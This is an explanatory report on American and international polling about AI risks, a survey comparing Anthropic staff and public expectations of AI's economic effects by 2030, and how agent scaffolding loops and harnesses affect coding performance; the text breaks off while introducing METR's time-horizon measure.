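Anthropic also asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. AI companies were trusted by 15%, the lowest share of any institution listed. The federal government was trusted by 20% and independent experts by 43%, though the word "independent" may have raised the experts' figure. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, respondents included among their top three choices legal liability for AI companies (47%), putting safety before growth (44%), and slowing development (27%).

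People who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss (54% against 70%) and dependency (46% against 62%) than people who never did. Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to use AI alongside their own skills, or show them its limits. However, people who already like AI are more likely to use it daily, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. Education probably doesn't explain the difference, because the heaviest users were more likely than average to have a degree, and graduates worried more about job loss.

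About 6% of respondents used AI daily both at work and at home. They were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list and less likely to want AI slowed down. But they were at least as likely to want the government involved in developing and regulating AI (74%, compared with 71% of all respondents).

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has a commercial interest in what the public thinks about AI, chose the survey's list of harms, and presented the results alongside its own policy proposals. But it also published the unflattering result on trust, so it is unlikely to have been seeking only favorable results. Other polls support its main finding about jobs. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac each found that at least 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

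The sample is a more serious problem. The stated margin of error is only 0.6 points, but YouGov's panel is opt-in, and the weighting covered state, age, gender, education and ethnicity but not AI use. If the panel contains too many AI users, the survey probably understates public worry, because users worried less.

Volunteers who answer carelessly also cause errors, mostly in estimates of rare opinions. Suppose 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random. If 64% of the others say yes, the poll will show about 63%. If only 3% of the others say yes, it will show nearly 8%, more than double the true figure. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the question to its randomly recruited panel. Careless answers should affect Anthropic's job-loss figure fairly little, but a surprising result about a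 small minority in an opt-in poll needs checking.

### Three ways to ask about human survival

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 73% were at least somewhat concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. In Anthropic's survey, fewer than half were at least somewhat worried about AI going rogue.

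Opinion may have changed in the ten months between the surveys, and AI could threaten human survival without going rogue, for instance if terrorists used it to make a weapon. The format probably matters too, because Quinnipiac asked people about the danger directly, while Anthropic's respondents had to pick it out of a list of 20. When asked directly, it is hard to say you are not at all concerned about human survival. Quinnipiac's wording is also easy to agree with, since a person who thinks the chance of disaster is 2% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause one.

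Believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to have little effect on voters' priorities. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. The poll found that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought it was likely and did. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These last two figures are rough because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

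Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Some voters may also have answered the extinction question without much thought. And because voters could choose only two issues, someone struggling to pay for rent and health care would have no choice left for AI, however seriously they took it.

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, show what comes to mind without a prompt. When Pew Research Center asked Americans to explain their feelings about AI this way in 2021, job loss was already among the top reasons for concern (*How Americans think about artificial intelligence*). Unprompted answers tend to make extinction look like a minor worry. Even among the AI researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, only 3% named it as their greatest concern.

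One person can give all of these answers honestly. A nurse might worry most about her pay, slightly less about AI taking jobs, and a little about AI ending the world. She would count towards Quinnipiac's 73%, name the cost of living as her top issue, and write "jobs" in answer to an open question. So a campaigner who says most Americans fear extinction from AI and a lobbyist who says hardly any voters care about AI could both be citing accurate polls.

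Open questions can also miss harms, because people can't name a harm they don't know about. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short stories, based on real incidents, about a fictional chatbot that went wrong. The participants brought up a wide range of risks. They readily noticed failures in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they often missed problems that came from developers' decisions, such as how a company had collected its data. People can fail to raise a practice themselves and still oppose it when asked. When Loakman and Lin asked directly about training on public data without consent, 90% of their public sample objected.

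### Harm to the country and harm to oneself

Americans expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities in general and 30% feared it would make their own job obsolete, up from 56% and 21% in April 2025, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Eom and colleagues also found that 49% rated AI's risk to society as high, while 24% rated the risk to themselves as high. About a quarter expected large benefits for society, and about a quarter expected large benefits for themselves.

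This could be wishful thinking, but both expectations could be correct. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and four-fifths of workers would be right to expect to keep theirs. A poll about personal risk would also miss people's concern for others. A retired teacher, for example, has no job to lose but may worry about her former pupils.

### Other countries

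Americans are unusually negative about AI, though these figures also depend on the answer options. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans thought AI's present effect on society was negative, 10% thought it was positive, and most called it mixed. Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

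Views of AI also differ widely between Western countries. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, describes the pollster Mandate's survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in the continental European countries.

But the Europeans were not especially enthusiastic. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. If these answers came from the same question as the 35%, only about a fifth of continental Europeans were positive. Dessewffy thinks this shows that the public hasn't made up its mind. That explanation fits the "don't know" answers better than the neutral ones, which may also come from people with mixed feelings.

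Mandate found that 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. Dessewffy suggests that the low figures in Britain and the United States reflect scepticism. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found almost the reverse in a wider range of countries. Wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Neither comparison shows how using AI affects a person's opinion. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, and among Americans in Anthropic's survey, daily users were less worried than other respondents.

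Mandate's American sample may also contain too many AI users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults used chatbots at all in February and roughly a quarter used them daily. Mandate's weekly figure of 47% a few months later is possible, but only if use grew fast or nearly everyone who uses chatbots does so every week.

### Do people act on their worries?

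AI use has kept growing while opinion of AI has become more negative. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). In the same Pew survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one.

People who use AI can still be sincere when they tell pollsters they expect it to cause harm. Most of the harms they name would come from what companies and other users do, so one person can't prevent them by giving up a chatbot. An office worker who fears that AI will cost jobs may have more reason to learn to use it, particularly if their employer expects them to. Growing use is good evidence that people find AI useful, but weak evidence of whether they expect it to be good for society.

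Voting is a better test, because voters can decide something together that none of them could achieve alone. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres almost everywhere, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

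On this subject, at least, people voted in line with earlier polls. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Mandate found that 63% thought one next door would be bad news. The places that voted weren't a random sample, though, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

The votes are weaker evidence about the other harms in the surveys. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* lists electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) among the reasons for opposition in Quinnipiac's poll. A town can avoid these problems by refusing a data centre, but job losses and misinformation would reach it even if the data centre were built elsewhere. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and expects AI to do a lot of good could still vote against a data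 centre that might raise their electricity bill.

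## Do the groups expect different abilities or different consequences?

Most polls about AI ask only for an overall verdict, so they can't show whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what effects it will have. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which Anthropic tried to separate the two. Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions.

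The researchers chose Anthropic's staff because they build and use the most advanced AI every day, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study. The staff came from every department, so not all were technologists, and they gave their own views, not the company's official forecast. The research team included economists Charles Jones of Stanford, who studies economic growth, and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

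### Five beliefs about AI at work

Sacher and colleagues asked separately about capability, adoption, autonomy, time saved and re-employment. A payroll clerk's job shows why one need not follow from another. AI might be able to reconcile the accounts (capability), but her employer might not buy it (adoption). If the employer does buy it, she might still have to approve each step (autonomy), and checking the results might take nearly as long as the work used to (time saved). If the firm then needs fewer clerks and lets her go, the effect on unemployment depends on how soon she finds another job (re-employment). Someone could therefore expect very large gains in capability and still expect the economy to change slowly.

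For capability, the researchers asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

### Agreement about today, disagreement about 2030

The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, but very different answers about 2030 and about how much time AI saves. The unemployment figures in the table come from IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider's coverage.

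| Answer | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | over half |
| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
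| What most expect unemployment to be in 2030 | about 8% or lower | above 12% |

The gap on Nobel-level discoveries is 52 points, and differences between people's jobs can't explain it, since everyone was judging the same ability. But "Nobel-level" is vague, because Nobel committees often wait decades before honouring a discovery. Two people could see the same result in 2030 and disagree about whether it qualified.

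The 47-point gap in working hours is harder to interpret because each person judged their own job. A mechanic who answers 10% and an AI researcher who answers 95% might agree about what AI will be able to do. Americans are more likely than Anthropic's staff to do physical or service work. IT之家 reports that people in repair, production and transport expected AI to be able to take over the least of their work, while people in technology, business and finance expected more. The median Anthropic employee thought AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

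The answers about time saved make it less clear that the groups agree about the present, because people can agree that AI writes a good report and still get very different amounts of help from it. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, based on a probability sample of 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026, indicates that most workers were not handing tasks over to AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

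Some evidence suggests that the staff's time savings are real. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. They also followed individual employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new tools. But the extra code is not necessarily useful, and supervision takes time too. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

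### From beliefs to economic growth

Sacher and colleagues then estimated how fast American GDP, the total value of what the country produces, would grow in 2030 if each person's expectations came true. They did this by entering the answers into an economic model that Anthropic had published in September. The median estimate was 5.4% for American adults and 17.1% for Anthropic staff. Actual growth was 2.2% in 2025.

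None of the respondents had to forecast growth. An employee could expect AI to do most of her job and still find 17% growth absurd. The figures show what her beliefs imply if the model correctly describes how an economy works.

Anthropic originally used the model to produce three scenarios. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the mildest, in which AI is a helpful assistant with an effect similar to the internet's. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly without supervision. The table uses the projections charted in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), which begin with an economy of about $31 trillion in January 2026, and the growth rates are calculated from those projections.

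| Scenario | Size of the economy, January 2030 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.6 trillion | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 4.1% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 9.4% |

Growth in the extreme scenario speeds up over the period, eventually reaching 15% according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). So the median American's answers put the economy near the substantial scenario, while the median employee's go slightly beyond the one Anthropic called extreme.

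The public's 5.4% is more than double the current growth rate, so it is not a sceptical figure. Yet in older figures reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, only 21% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 69% of experts. People may expect AI to save a lot of time but doubt that they will share in the gains. They may also never have thought about what their expectations imply for growth.

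A simplified calculation shows how the gap becomes so large. It is illustrative, and only the 28% and 75% come from the survey. Suppose AI can do 28% of an American worker's hours, she uses it for half of those hours, and it halves the time they take. Suppose it can do 75% of an Anthropic employee's hours, he uses it for four-fifths of them, and it cuts the time by three-quarters. The savings are:

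- American worker: 0.28 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 7% of all hours
- Anthropic employee: 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 45% of all hours

In a 40-hour week, she saves just under 3 hours and he saves 18. His figure for AI's share of the work is 2.7 times hers, his rate of use is 1.6 times hers, and his saving on each task is 1.5 times hers. These three differences multiply, so he saves more than six times as much time. If both spent the saved hours on more of the same work, her output would rise by about 8% and his by about 82%.

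In this example, the biggest difference comes from how much of the job AI can do, but in the study's own breakdown, beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap in growth. One possible reason is that counting hours understates the effect of large time savings. If AI cuts the time for a task by half, a worker can do two in the time one used to take, and if it cuts the time by 90%, she can do ten. A few very large savings can therefore strongly affect an estimate of output while adding little to the number of hours saved.

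The groups' expectations don't divide neatly into abilities and consequences, because how much time AI saves depends partly on what the model can do, but also on a person's tools, their skill in using them and how much checking the work needs.

### Disagreement that the model can't detect

Sacher and colleagues put everybody's answers through the same model, so differences in the results can't reflect disagreement about how the economy responds to AI, except where that disagreement affects people's answers about adoption or re-employment. The model will still produce a high growth figure for someone who thinks AI will do most office work but that other parts of the economy will keep growth slow.

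Some economists largely agree with technologists about AI's abilities but expect the economic effects to come slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because they expect long delays before AI affects GDP. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they still call "massive".

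Their baseline is close to the figure implied by the public's answers, even though their view of AI's abilities is closer to that of Anthropic's staff. If they are right, 17.1% is far too high even if the staff are correct about every task in the survey. It is high even by the industry's standards. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AI could raise growth to something like 10–15% a year.

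Anthropic's staff disagree with the public mainly about how capable AI will become and how much time it saves, but with economists like Moll and Imas mainly about what consequences those capabilities would have.

### AI's share of the work and unemployment

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra 10 percentage points of their job that people expect AI to do goes with 1 extra point of expected unemployment. If someone who expects AI to do 28% of their job expects unemployment of 7.5%, someone who expects it to do 75% will expect about 12.2%. Those unemployment figures are close to the groups' forecasts, so the staff's higher forecast could come entirely from expecting more capable AI.

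The researchers conclude that the groups don't seem to hold different theories of the labour market, and that they differ in their experience of what AI can do. The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Someone who thinks AI is a big deal may give high answers to both questions without having a theory that connects them. A plumber could also expect AI to do almost none of his own work and still predict mass unemployment among accountants, which would weaken the link between the two answers among workers in general.

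Anthropic's staff expect more from AI than the public does, including more unemployment. In 2024, by contrast, Pew found that experts were less likely than the public to expect job losses. The results don't contradict each other, because Pew asked different experts a different question two years earlier. But they make it hard to describe people in the industry as simply more optimistic.

People can expect AI to take over much of their work without fearing for their own jobs. In the survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), over a third thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks, yet they were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, so they were far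 from typical workers.

### Weak points in the survey

The polling company Morning Consult drew the American sample from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. It weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Such panels tend to have too many AI users and some careless answers. Both faults would probably make the public look more like Anthropic's staff, so the true gap may be larger.

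The treatment of uncertainty makes the groups look further apart on some questions. Sacher and colleagues offered "don't know" only to the public, though staff could skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know" on each question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. But this can't explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. If 21% of the public had been unsure and all of them had said yes instead, the public's figure would have risen from 39% to about 52%, still far below the staff's 91%.

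Missing answers are a bigger problem for the growth estimate. Half of the American sample, roughly 5,500 people, answered questions about 2030, and the other half answered questions about 2027. Only 3,259 of the 2030 group answered everything the model needed, compared with 1,093 of the 1,334 staff. The 5.4% estimate therefore reflects only the roughly 60% of the 2030 group who gave an opinion on every subject, and they may follow AI more closely than the rest.

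Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September. The implied growth rate barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%, while the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. The repeat makes it less likely that the August results were a fluke, but it can't show that the panel is representative, because the same kind of volunteers would bias both surveys in the same way.

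Anthropic's employees could have high expectations for several reasons, which a survey of one company's staff can't separate. They benefit if people expect rapid progress, and people who already expect it are probably more likely to take a job there. They also have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release. Their forecast of high unemployment hardly looks like advertising, but it isn't strong evidence that they think independently of the company either, because Amodei has publicly given similar warnings.

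Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the researchers, said the company was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, and that what happens there may preview what happens elsewhere. If so, by early 2028 ordinary offices should look something like Anthropic did in August 2026. That seems too soon for many of them. Anthropic writes software, pays for as much AI as its staff can use and employs people who chose to work on AI, and few other employers will have all of these advantages by then.

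### Experts outside Anthropic

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's experts are not all from one company, and they also expect faster progress than the public does, so loyalty or financial interest among Anthropic's staff probably isn't the only reason for the Anthropic result.

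But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of LEAP experts' forecasts fell far short of laboratory heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The experts also disagreed a lot with each other. Differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Many of the experts an Anthropic employee might cite to a sceptical relative could therefore hold views closer to the relative's.

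LEAP's sample of the public is also biased, because it consists largely of especially engaged people who had taken part in earlier research. Weighting the sample to match the population doesn't correct for this. If these people know more about AI than the average American, the gap between experts and the public may be wider than LEAP found.

The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported one early LEAP result. It had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030, but it reported their answers as the probabilities of each outcome. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The error does not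 affect the comparison across LEAP's other forecasts.

### Forecasts that have already come due

Most of the forecasts can't be checked until their dates arrive, but a few can already be compared with events, and the clearest of these concerns ability. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. By September 2026, Moll and Imas could cite OpenAI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as a sign of the explosion in capabilities.

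The event happened about 14 years before the deadline, which suggests that many of the experts expected slower progress in mathematics than has taken place. That doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong. The early result supports the people who expected the most from AI's abilities, but it gives much less support to their views on jobs or growth, since a proof is easy to check and has little immediate effect on how an office runs.

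*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the AI use that American businesses predicted in a Census Bureau survey with what they later reported. Between 2023 and 2026, adoption was first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to their predictions. Businesses therefore seem to have become better at predicting their own use, but the survey's predictions cover only about the next six months, so we can infer little about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

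People's estimates of time saved have tended to be too high, at least with older systems. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Anthropic (2026) studied Claude use in November 2025 and halved its productivity estimate after accounting for failed tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When businesses used Claude through its programming interface, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and 45% of those that would take over five hours.

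Failures reduce the time AI saves because somebody has to redo the work. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand and one hour with AI, but the AI fails a third of the time and the person then does the task by hand. The average time becomes 2 hours 20 minutes, so the saving drops from 75% to about 42%. Newer models fail less often, and a user who corrects the model along the way may avoid starting again. Still, the 59% of Anthropic staff who reported very large savings may have been thinking of times when the AI succeeded.

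Sacher and colleagues compare what the two groups expect AI to be able to do by 2027 as well as by 2030, so both groups can soon be scored on the same tasks. LEAP's panelists have forecast near-term results on METR's time-horizon benchmark, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and they have begun to revise predictions they first made in 2025. These comparisons will mostly test beliefs about ability. The growth figures will take longer to check. If growth in 2030 falls far short of 17%, the staff may have overestimated AI, or the model may have overestimated AI's effect on the economy.

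## What does running a model in a loop add to what it can do?

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file, run a program or find out whether its answer was right. An agent can do these things because ordinary software passes the model's text to other programs and passes the results back. Developers call this software scaffolding, or a harness. Shumer's four-hour coding runs depended on it, and so do the agents that Anthropic's staff use. So some of the disagreement about what AI can do is about whether to count what the scaffolding contributes.

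### The loop, step by step

Most scaffolding has a simple loop at its centre. Here is one for fixing software, in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program):

```
history = the goal and a list of available tools
repeat up to 50 times:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished":
        run the tests
        if they all pass: stop and report success
        result = the list of failed tests
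    else:
        result = run(action)
    add action and result to history
stop and report failure
```

The model appears in only one line. On each turn it reads the goal and the history so far, then writes its next action, such as a command to search the code. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the history, which the model reads on the next turn. The model doesn't otherwise remember earlier turns.

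*MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures that select what the model sees, carry out its actions, and determine when to stop. A fault in any of them can make a good model fail. For example, if the software leaves an error message out of the history, the model can't respond to it.

In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method that runs a model in a loop, alternating between written reasoning and actions. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI*, calls it a key step, since most work at the time was about getting models to produce better text. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, applied a similar loop to whatever goal a user typed in. The same year, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much developers could improve a model without retraining it. Some techniques helped as much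 as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training computation, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. Those estimates are for models that are now very old.

### One bug, from report to passing test

Suppose a hotel notices that its website undercharges guests by one night if they stay over the weekend when the clocks go forward.

A developer could describe the problem to a chatbot and get a single reply. The reply might be good, since a model could guess that the site counts hours and that one day that weekend has only 23. But the model hasn't seen the code and can't run its own suggestion, so the developer has to run the loop by hand, finding the right file, pasting in the fix, testing it and reporting any error back to the chatbot.

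An agent might do the same job like this:

1. It searches the code and finds a function that takes the hours between two midnights, divides by 24 and drops the remainder. A three-night stay that weekend lasts 71 hours, so the function returns 2.
2. It writes a test that requires the answer 3, runs it and sees it fail.
3. It changes the function to round up instead of down, and the new test passes.
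4. It runs the site's other tests, and one of them now fails. When the clocks go back in autumn, a three-night stay lasts 73 hours, and rounding up gives 4.
5. It rewrites the function to count calendar dates instead of hours. All the tests pass and the loop stops.

The agent's first fix was wrong, though it would have looked convincing in a chat reply. The agent corrected it only because somebody had already written a test for autumn. Without that test, the agent would have reported success at step 4, and the hotel would have started overcharging guests every year.

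### Additions to the basic loop

Tools determine which actions an agent can take. A coding agent may not need many. The harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line that it can use to run other programs. Commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

Shortening the history or storing notes helps an agent with long jobs. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long history eventually fills it. The software can then shorten the history, or the agent can save notes in a file to read later. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two ways of handling the history, using a deliberately small window of 20,480 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). One version gave the model the whole conversation in order, while the other shortened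 old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 with the second version. Current models can usually read far more than this, so the gain on an ordinary job would probably be smaller.

The software can also run several attempts and select one. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one good result. The system then succeeds 92% of the time if tests reliably identify a good result, but only 40% of the time if it picks at random. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, chooses among proposed actions at every step. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

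Finally, an agent can hand parts of a job to other agents. In Claude Code, the main agent can start a second one to search a large body of code and report back. This saves space in the main agent's history, but if the summary contains a mistake, the main agent may rely on it without noticing.

### How checks stop errors from accumulating

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

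Now suppose the software checks each step and allows one retry. If the check is perfect, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 95%. If the check catches only a share *c* of the errors, the chance of getting a step right is:

0.95 + 0.05 × *c* × 0.95

| Errors the check catches | Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
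|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

This is why loops help most on verifiable tasks, and it quantifies the contrast Kahn drew between code and legal work. Without an automatic check, another model can review the result, but it may well miss the same problems as the first.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the check never rejects correct work, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. The last assumption is often too optimistic, because a model that misinterpreted the task will probably do so again. If retries worked only half the time, even a perfect check would raise the final figure to just 60%. But real agents can retry more than once, and error messages often give them new information.

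In METR's tests, repeated attempts at the same task were far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Six attempts could therefore produce at least one success on only about two-thirds of the tasks, compared with 98% if each attempt had been a coin toss.

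There is some direct evidence that checking helps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests agents under standard conditions. The researchers used a language model to analyse 1,634 records of agents at work. Agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since easy tasks may also be easier to check. Letting a model reason for longer was less reliable, and left accuracy the same or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons.

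The newest models' weaknesses fit the same pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. An office worker and a programmer could therefore see quite different rates of progress from the same models.

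### The same model in different scaffolding

Researchers can measure how much scaffolding matters by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. Some comparisons show large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a coding benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Position* (2026) found that one model's results on a benchmark of command-line tasks varied by 20 points or more between scaffolds.

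Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials on coding, science, web browsing and customer service. A specialised scaffold beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark of scientific work, and in 11 of 12 on a coding benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed results from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after allowing for cost and differences between benchmarks.

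More careful experiments on coding have found much smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. In a typical comparison, switching harness changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently the best. METR (2026) had reached a similar result in February when it compared its own simple scaffolds with the coding companies' products. Claude Code was no better than a ReAct loop for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex was no better than Triframe for GPT-5.

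Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Many published comparisons rely on a single run, but Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs differed by up to 6 points. Researchers also sometimes connected a harness to the benchmark badly. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. The leaderboard's results also cover older models and tasks such as web browsing, where the choice of tools may matter more than in coding.

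Some harness effects seem real, but they depend on the model. The OpenCode harness was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with one model and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40 across harnesses, while success rates differed by at most 8 points.

The coding experiments compare one loop with another, so they don't measure how much the loop itself adds over a single reply from the same model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would look "amazing" next to a baseline without tools. Most plausibly, a very simple loop already gives a strong model most of the benefit, at least in coding, and elaborate versions add much less.

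### Different models in the same scaffolding

Changing the model usually makes a bigger difference. The table shows the share of the 45 hardest tasks that three of Liu and Han's models solved, averaged where runs were repeated.

| Average share of tasks solved | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
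| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |

The weakest of these models solved at most a third of the tasks in any harness, and the strongest solved at least 80% in all three. Liu and Han also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where results varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because the comparison used only three models, all at their highest reasoning setting, and a wider range would probably have raised it. Even with this narrow range, the model explained nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold.

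### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how quickly these systems are improving. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has this form:

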